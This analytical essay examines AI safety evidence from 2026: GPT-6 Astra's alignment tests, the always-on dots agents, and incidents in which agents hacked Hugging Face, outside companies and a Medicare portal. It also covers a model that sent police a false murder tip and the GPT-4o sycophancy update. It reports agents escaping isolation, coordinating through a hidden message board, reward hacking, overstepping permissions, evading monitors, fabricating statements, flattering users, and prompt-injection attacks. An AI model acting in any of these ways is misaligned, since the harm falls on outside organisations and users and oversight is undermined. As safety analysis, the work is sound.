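*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* accepts that Astra behaves much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use, but treats its zero attempts on the planted targets as a warning. Until now, misaligned models have usually misbehaved openly even when they were almost certain to be caught, which has given researchers early examples to study. A model that suddenly never does this may have better values, or it may have learned to wait until nobody is watching. According to the essay, a fall in attempts of 50% to 75% would have been good news, but a fall of nearly 100% is suspicious.

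The essay states a range, so it isn't open to the objection that critics would have found fault with any number. Its argument is strongest where a model can tell that it would be caught. But two cheaper models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also made no attempts on the planted targets. Luna is the cheapest of the three, and OpenAI found Sol much less able than Astra to control its written reasoning. If all three behave alike, a shared change in training explains this more simply than unusually skilful concealment by Astra.

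That change may still have been narrow. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that the largest improvements were in contrived situations related to the Hugging Face incident, and that Astra differed less from GPT-5.6 Sol in realistic work. It suggests that OpenAI may have trained away particular faults without fixing the underlying problem. The AISI simulations support part of this criticism, because Astra still attacked outside targets when tempted in a different way, but they do not show that Astra was hiding a motive in OpenAI's test.

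OpenAI has conceded some of the critics' points. On 9 September it revised the system card to stress that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, but maintained that "in some real sense Astra is more aligned than Sol". The tests support this comparison between two OpenAI models, but they can't support OpenAI's broader claim that Astra was the most aligned model available from any company, because the system card's alignment tests did not include competitors' models.

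## Dots, the same model with more permissions and more time

On 29 September 2026, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working when nobody is talking to them. Dots run on Astra, so the launch gave the same model more permissions and autonomy. Of the releases discussed here, this is the closest to an experiment on exposure, though an imperfect one because OpenAI also added safeguards.

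### What a dot can do

Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email and Slack, and often delegates tasks to other agents. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting and debugging computer systems among its uses. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats an OpenAI example in which a dot found that an early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

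OpenAI limits what dots do on their own. Between conversations, a dot can look through connected apps and run scheduled checks, but its background research is read-only (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users choose which apps to connect and can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

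The read-only rule narrows a dot's permissions when its user is least likely to be watching. It doesn't remove the danger of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. A dot might read a malicious email overnight and act on it the next morning, when it can send messages again.

### What OpenAI carried over and what it tested again

OpenAI assessed dots in an appendix to Astra's system card, which it published on launch day.

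| Part of the risk | What OpenAI did for dots |
|---|---|
| Capability | Kept Astra's ratings: Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry |
| Propensity | Reran several of Astra's alignment tests and built new ones for long-running work |
| Safeguards | Wrote a new policy on when to ask the user, extended its misalignment monitoring to dots, and checked that its cyber misuse safeguards worked about as well as in Codex |
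| Decision | Prepared a separate Safeguards Report, on which the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership based their approval |

Keeping the capability ratings is mostly reasonable. OpenAI rates a model by the most that testers can get it to do with good tools, so a new product should not change the rating if the original tests were thorough. The cybersecurity rating was already at the top level.

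The argument is weaker for AI self-improvement, where Astra had rated below High. OpenAI's definition of High refers to a mid-career engineer, and an agent that works around the clock and directs other agents is closer to that than a model that waits for a prompt. The appendix's capability section covers only the other two categories.

### More time on one task

Dots have a new setting, a time budget, that guides how long they work. To test its effect, OpenAI gave Astra a clock, a tool for waiting, and a simulated deadline between four minutes and a year away.

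| Astra's failures | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an action that an automatic reviewer had refused | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Persisted after a warning | 17.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacked a planted target | Not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Did not admit that its search tool was unavailable | 3.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The length of the time budget made little difference. Astra persisted after warnings slightly less often when it had a year, but it also spent less simulated time on the tasks, so OpenAI cautions that it may have been less engaged rather than more obedient. In the search test, all four rates were higher than Astra's 1.6% at its maximum reasoning budget, but far below GPT-5.6 Sol's 77.8%.

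These tests changed how much time the model had for a single task. A simulated deadline doesn't reproduce the messages, files and old instructions that a dot will also have to deal with after someone has used it for a year.

### The same model under a different policy

OpenAI also ran dots on a harder version of its workplace tests, made up of the cases most likely to produce misalignment. The rate of severe misalignment was 0.84%, slightly lower than the same model's rate in Codex.

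This result doesn't show that the extra autonomy was harmless, because the dots runs also used the new confirmation policy, and the dots software gave that policy higher priority than Codex gives its own. Wider exposure could have raised the rate while the stricter policy lowered it. A policy of this kind had already cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by more than half in the original version of these tests. Running dots with the Codex policy, and Codex with the dots policy, would separate the two effects.

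Another new test changed the situation partway through a task, for instance by revoking a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. The four failures were among the other 32 episodes, a rate of one in eight, and in each failure OpenAI found some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do. Because 17 episodes is a small sample, the true failure rate for explicit permission changes could be as high as 16% at the usual 95% confidence level.

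### From seven tasks to twelve

The most informative of the new tests gave a dot a series of related tasks in one persistent environment. Each episode had a first task, five or ten in between, and a final task. The limits of the dot's authority often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and the dot had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense.

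OpenAI found no severe violations but did find moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document. It describes moderate violations as actions "a reasonable user may not strongly object to". The share of samples with a moderate violation rose from 8.6% with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten.

Some increase is inevitable, because a longer episode has more chances to go wrong. Suppose that every task has the same chance *p* of a violation and that the tasks are independent. The seven-task result then gives *p*, which in turn predicts the twelve-task result:

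> 1 − (1 − p)⁷ = 8.6%, so p ≈ 1.3%
>
> 1 − (1 − p)¹² ≈ 14%

The observed 19.7% is higher than the predicted 14% and corresponds to about 1.8% per task, roughly 40% more than in the shorter episodes. If the difference is real, longer use raises the rate of misbehaviour as well as the number of opportunities for it, so multiplying a rate from short tests by the amount of use would underestimate the harm.

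OpenAI does not state how many episodes it ran, so the published figures can't establish whether the gap between prediction and result is real. A share that rounds to 19.7% requires at least 61 episodes. With 100 episodes of each length, chance could easily produce a gap this large. OpenAI would need about 470 of each length to rule out chance at the 95% level, and about 75 of each to rule it out for the increase from 8.6% to 19.7%.

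A real difference could also arise without the model getting worse as it goes along. If a dot can carry information from any earlier task into any later one, the number of opportunities for a violation depends on the number of pairs of tasks, which is 21 for seven tasks and 66 for twelve. If the chance of a violation per pair is constant, extrapolating from the seven-task result gives about 25% for twelve tasks. The observed figure lies between this and the 14% predicted by counting tasks.

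If the chance is fixed for each task, clearing a dot's memory halfway through would not help. If the problem comes from leftover information, clearing the memory after six of the twelve tasks would leave only 30 pairs and cut the predicted rate from 25% to 12%. OpenAI could test the two explanations by running the twelve-task episodes with and without this break. It has found that setting an explicit reasoning budget improved the results with twelve tasks, so at least one product setting affects the rate.

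Real users will give a dot many more tasks than the twelve in the test, and the violation rate was still rising when the test ended. Even at 1.3% per task, the chance of at least one moderate violation would reach 47% after 50 tasks. This figure doesn't predict ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately made the test's limits hard to infer.

### Whether the safeguards catch what dots get wrong

Auto-review is a separate check on a dot's actions, in which a second model can block certain commands. OpenAI tested it by editing records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the user's permission from a message. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories. The reviewer generally did well but was somewhat weaker when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

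Unclear authorisation also made the chained tasks difficult for the dots themselves. Misaligned actions are therefore probably more likely in the same situations where they are less likely to be stopped, so multiplying the two average rates would give too low an answer. In an invented example, half of a dot's tasks are clear and half are ambiguous. The dot oversteps in 1% of the clear tasks and 9% of the ambiguous ones, and the reviewer misses 10% of the violations in clear tasks and 50% of those in ambiguous ones. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 30%, gives 15 unstopped violations per 1,000 tasks, but the correct figure is 23.

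OpenAI also tested whether working longer helps Astra evade monitoring. With a 30-minute time budget, it evaded monitors about as often as without one. It almost never succeeded against a sensitive monitor that could see everything it did. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice sometimes failed to give an incident the top priority, which alerts the security team.

### Hostile emails and the number of users

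Because dots keep reading new messages, OpenAI tested them against prompt injection. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by an automated attacker. The attacker tried to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. All 16,600 attacks failed, as did 2,638 further attempts in which the attacker used the dot's responses to improve its next email.

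This is a strong result, but how much reassurance it offers depends on how many dots there are. Zero successes in 16,600 attempts is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate of up to about one in 5,500. Suppose each dot receives one comparable attack a week:

| Dots in use | Attacks per year | Successful attacks per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 520,000 | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 52 million | 9,400 |

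These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They also assume the attacks were independent. Attacks that reached the same dot in the same run may not have been, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Human testers found weaknesses that the automated tests did not. OpenAI rewrote its confirmation policies in response, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It considered the remaining known vulnerabilities acceptable because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation, along with either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several apps.

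Part of that argument depends on what customers do. A user who is tired of approving every step may tell a dot never to ask. OpenAI tested that instruction in some scenarios, but a million users will give many permissive instructions that no tester thought of. The accounts they connect vary just as much. The human tests covered email, calendars, shopping and business work, while 4,000 apps can form about eight million pairs. A dot connected to a company's payroll and its chief executive's email can do far more harm than one connected to a calendar and a recipe app.

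### Reassessing a product

OpenAI published a reassessment of dots, though the Preparedness Framework's clause on deployment conditions may not have required one. Other companies could follow the same method of keeping the capability results, repeating the behavioural tests in the new product, and rechecking the safeguards. Under California's SB 53, a company could probably launch a similar product without publishing anything, since the model itself would be unchanged.

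However, the reassessment sets no limit on how widely dots can be deployed. OpenAI began with a gradual rollout to its Pro and Business Premium plans and a beta for Enterprise customers, according to Reynar. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* also describes specialist dots for organisations. The appendix does not specify how many users the evidence is sufficient for or what level of use would lead OpenAI to test again, so its conclusion that the safeguards are sufficient would apply equally to 10,000 dots and to 10 million.

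Independent accounts from the first days after launch are too limited to fill this gap. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026) reported that dots stumbled in a live demonstration, which is evidence about reliability rather than misalignment. In *OpenAI’s Dots*, Voorhees wrote that he was using his dot "more and more" within days of setting it up. He is only one user, but if others do the same, exposure will grow even without new customers.

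OpenAI could measure the effect directly, because it monitors Astra for misalignment in both Codex and dots. For each product, it could publish the number of serious flags per 1,000 tasks, along with the number of tasks.

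## Test environments that reached real systems

OpenAI deliberately gave dots wider permissions and tested them before launch. In several incidents in 2026, by contrast, AI models took unauthorised actions on real company and government systems during tests and internal work that their developers considered low-risk. None of these runs involved customers.

Testers measuring cyber capability deliberately make a model more dangerous. They switch off the classifiers that would block an attack and set problems that reward persistence, which makes a harmful action more likely. The test is still safe if the model can reach only simulated targets. A mistake about what the model can reach therefore does the most damage when the developer has already removed the other protections.

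### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises that OpenAI later adapted to test Astra. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found ways onto the internet and used a shared internal service as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up work.

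Many of the agents were trying to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Many already had the right answer but thought the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader didn't check this, so their further attacks did not raise their scores.

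The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI misjudged the agents' access, even after the first warnings. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know what the board meant, and by 8 July agents had recreated the board.

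OpenAI also misjudged the model's propensity. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's training records contained evidence of both increases, but the company found them only after the incident, using monitors it had improved with hindsight.

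The message board let an agent that succeeded share its method with the others, so their failures were not independent. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. If they work separately, an average of one will get out. If the first to succeed tells all the others how, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 get out, and the average rises to about 630. Some agents declined to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Another hesitated, then continued when a different agent posted a go-ahead.

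After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Measurements of the same model in ChatGPT could therefore have greatly underestimated how often it would make such attempts in the test.

### Four Claude cases in supposed simulations

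OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases among 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January. Claude's task in each exercise was to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built the tests, had noticed.

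| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target; downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
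| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, later realised its mistake and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which would mean it had misjudged only the models' access. By September, it had changed its mind and identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

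The internal model's decision to stop, which had also seemed encouraging in July, may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

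### When a model thinks its surroundings are simulated

Telling Claude that it had no internet access left a mistake uncorrected and gave the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the test. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information that the model had received during its attack, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly said that the system was real after only about 1 in 100 of its actions.

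Anthropic then replayed parts of the attack with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, hints that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without the hints. When told outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

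The model's belief about its surroundings therefore affected its actions, but only when the evidence was conclusive. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, and its actions depended instead on whether it believed the attack was authorised. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

An error about exposure can therefore also spoil an estimate of propensity. Take an invented model that attacks outside systems in 40% of runs when it is convinced they are simulated, and in 1% when it is convinced they are real:

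| Setting | Share of runs in which the model thinks the systems are simulated | Runs with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cyber test | 95% | 38% |
| Ordinary use | 1% | 1.4% |
| Cyber test with the internet left on by mistake | 90% | 36% |

A developer that relied on the rate from ordinary use would underestimate the danger of the faulty test by a factor of about 26. The sealed test gives nearly the right rate, but the attacks in it hit only simulated systems, and the developer may count them as good results.

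Evaluation awareness usually makes a model look safer than it is. In a cyber exercise it can have the opposite effect, because the task is to attack. Anthropic's simulated replication of the Mythos 5 case does not resolve this problem. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

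In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Digital Trends reported that the institute had not told its agents to target real people or organisations, and did not know whether the agents understood that they had left the simulation. Because the access was intentional, correcting a network setting would not have prevented the incident.

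### A false murder tip from a small model

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models, including one by Claude Haiku 4.5. That model's system card, from October 2025, places it in Anthropic's "small, fast model class". Haiku 4.5 was below the capability thresholds that required ASL-3 safeguards.

On 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message and reports that the police system flagged it as spam. The police did not pass it on for investigation, but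 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic knew that Haiku 4.5 had access to live websites, but misjudged what the model could do with that access. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model needed no hacking skill to send the police a false tip, so a test of dangerous capabilities would not have identified the risk. The police department's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, stopped the tip. Because small models are cheap to run, they may have more opportunities to cause such trouble.

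The evidence about propensity is more ambiguous. Anthropic had asked the model to make up tasks and carry them out, so filling in a form was close to what it requested, but inventing a witness was not. Anthropic already did not trust one set of its behavioural tests of Haiku 4.5 to represent real situations, because the model so often said that the extreme scenarios were tests. But those scenarios would have revealed little about false statements on web forms even if the model had believed they were real.

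Other cases in the October report involved more obvious overreach. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in one case, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude models also exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions on paywalled data.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

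The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information.

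OpenAI had identified the breach by 12 August, while reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff did not see it until the next day.

The Medicare incident is perhaps the most worrying of these as evidence about propensity. In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's four cases, the models were told to attack something and attacked the wrong targets. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The Medicare agent was given a research task and attacked anyway. This shows that a model can turn to hacking without being told to, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's view of Claude, because the agent was another company's model and lacked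 the usual safeguards.

| Incident | Did the developer or tester misjudge access? | Did it misjudge propensity? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes; OpenAI thought the agents were isolated | Yes; OpenAI had missed the increase in cheating during training |
| Anthropic's four cases | Yes; the internet was on by mistake | Yes, though Anthropic at first thought otherwise |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | No; the internet was on deliberately | Probably |
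| False murder tip | Partly; Anthropic knew about the internet access but overlooked web forms | Partly; the task invited action but not a false witness statement |
| Medicare portal | Probably not; the research task suggests deliberate internet access | Yes; the task did not call for an attack |

### Isolation, monitoring and training

Both companies responded with measures of three kinds:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
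|---|---|---|
| Isolation and network limits | More isolated test environments; network controls designed so that one breach doesn't open the way to the internet or other internal systems | Stronger isolation for high-risk cyber tests; live internet access off for all internal evaluations since October |
| Monitoring | Automatic alerts to staff, who must pause the most serious cases unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes | A classifier that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person |
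| Alignment training | Rewards for stopping safely when a task is broken; training to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents | Repair or removal of training tasks that reward cheating; more alignment training |

Isolation is the most direct remedy when a developer has misjudged what a model can access, because it works regardless of how the model is inclined to behave. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. But OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before agents escaped from it, so a developer can't assume that isolation will hold. A developer also can't isolate an agent from the internet if the agent's job is to do research online.

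Monitoring can limit the damage when isolation fails. OpenAI found that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but its newer monitors that examine a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led them to classify the model's surroundings as simulated. A monitor that also checks actual network connections would be harder to mislead.

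Of the three, only alignment training tries to change what a model does when nothing is stopping it. To study the effect of flawed training, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or were open to it. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave as badly. This difference supports repairing the tasks, though Anthropic does not think they explain all of the misalignment. OpenAI also reported improvement when Astra left the planted targets alone in its later test.

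Better instructions also help, but their effect can fade quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to access, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to tell models not to use the internet, instead of telling them they have no access, because the instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network. Partners should also check that every exercise has a solution, since agents often look for other ways to finish an impossible task.

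OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and moved staff to security and alignment work. Anthropic briefly paused its cyber tests of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. In October it suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

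OpenAI's pause prevented new misaligned actions in the affected training runs while it lasted, and gave staff time to fix the tasks that might encourage them. Its lasting effect depends on those fixes, because a pause does not improve an existing model. Anthropic's suspension removes real internet access from every model in its internal evaluations, including small ones like Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic doesn't first need to identify which models misbehave. But Anthropic can't observe in those tests how its models behave on the real internet, where customers will use them. Simulated websites can replace some of that evidence, though a model may recognise them as simulated.

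### Why incident counts can't rank companies

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins during cyber tests and several further cases in its October report. These totals do not show which company's models misbehave more often, because they do not account for how many opportunities each company's models had to misbehave.

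The rate of break-ins in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which records are counted. Its July review found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its later search found seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because Anthropic had added many records of work in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. To calculate a useful rate, Anthropic would need to count only the runs in which a model had internet access and a comparable reason to attack.

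The number of incidents is also uncertain because it depends on how events are grouped. Anthropic counts four runs against one company as a single incident, and the Hugging Face break-in counts as one although many agents took part. The incidents vary widely in severity, from a false tip in a spam folder to control of another company's server.

Companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents and how readily they publish them. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached after its July review had not noticed the break-ins, so an AI company that never looked for such incidents could have reported none. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers then found traces of unauthorised activity, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on more websites.

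OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It then introduced a disclosure framework and published six more cases on 16 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Sam Altman said in October that more would follow, though none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). OpenAI's total of disclosed incidents could therefore rise because it was searching and reporting more thoroughly, even if its models were improving.

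Two invented companies show how misleading the published totals can be:

| | Published incidents | Share of incidents found and published | Actual incidents | Runs | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company X | 19 | 95% | 20 | 1 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| Company Y | 4 | 40% | 10 | 50 million | 1 in 5 million |

Company Y's models misbehave ten times as often as Company X's, but a ranking by published incidents would make Company X look worse because it has published almost five times as many. Such a ranking would also give Company X a reason to search less for incidents.

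METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them (57%) involved both overreach and deception. The catalogue is useful for learning how agents fail and for designing tests. But it can't show what share of all agent incidents involve both because, like other collections of cases, it includes only cases that someone noticed and documented.

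## The GPT-4o sycophancy update, a mild fault with a very large audience

In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage some of their worst ideas. The agents in the 2026 incidents did harm by getting into other organisations' computers, but ChatGPT needed no such access to do harm. Most of the flattery was harmless, and many people joked about it. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

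Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that the updated model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, discourages sycophancy, so the behaviour was misaligned by the company's own standard, even though many users liked it.

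### What changed in training

The update was to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained it. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response by combining several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and its training data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

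An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.4, and training will encourage flattery even though nobody set out to reward it.

### Why the tests did not stop it

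Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for. The company released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

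The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had trained the model to pursue, so it was not an independent check on the training. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that the approval was the problem.

OpenAI's account may also understate how clear the internal warning was. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model but lost the argument when the trial showed that users kept coming back. The Times describes that model as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, which is very close to sycophancy.

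Even a bad score for sycophancy might not have stopped the release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested how models answered questions about topics such as suicide and health. It used its tests for deception and false statements more to track progress than to block releases.

### Why no capability threshold would have caught it

The update changed GPT-4o's propensities, which the capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework don't measure. Any chatbot can flatter a user who asks it to, so a test of GPT-4o's maximum ability to flatter would probably have given much the same result before and after the update. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the earlier version would have crossed it too.

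Most individual replies also did too little harm to fall under a framework about mass death and economic disaster. The total harm depended on how many people received such replies and how vulnerable they were. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in 1,000 is vulnerable, and that a weekend of sycophantic replies leads one in 100 vulnerable users and one in a million others to make a seriously harmful decision.

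| | Users | Chance of a seriously harmful decision | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 500,000 | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| Other users | 499.5 million | 1 in 1 million | About 500 |

About nine in ten of the people harmed come from the vulnerable 0.1% of the audience. A trial with 50,000 randomly chosen users would include about 50 of these people and have a 58% chance of harming nobody. If it did harm someone, that person might still have given the replies a thumbs-up.

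### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but did not give the total number of users. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 0.07% of users is about 490,000 people, which implies a total of 700 million. The third column uses that total.

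| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 490,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |

The groups overlap, so adding the rows would count some people more than once. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. OpenAI compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, if 0.05% of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that found 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would flag 0.07% of users, and more than 40% of those flags would be false alarms.

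These percentages describe users rather than faults in the model, which may reply well to a person with suicidal thoughts and dangerously to someone with no sign of illness. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. To estimate the number of faults, OpenAI would need to multiply the number of sensitive messages by the share that received a bad response.

OpenAI published only the change in that share. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, GPT-4o's successor, had reduced the rate of unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80% across the three areas. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, which would leave 35,000 unsatisfactory responses per million sensitive messages, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave 3,500.

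### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. Testers' impressions could be enough to block one, even if user trials looked good. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

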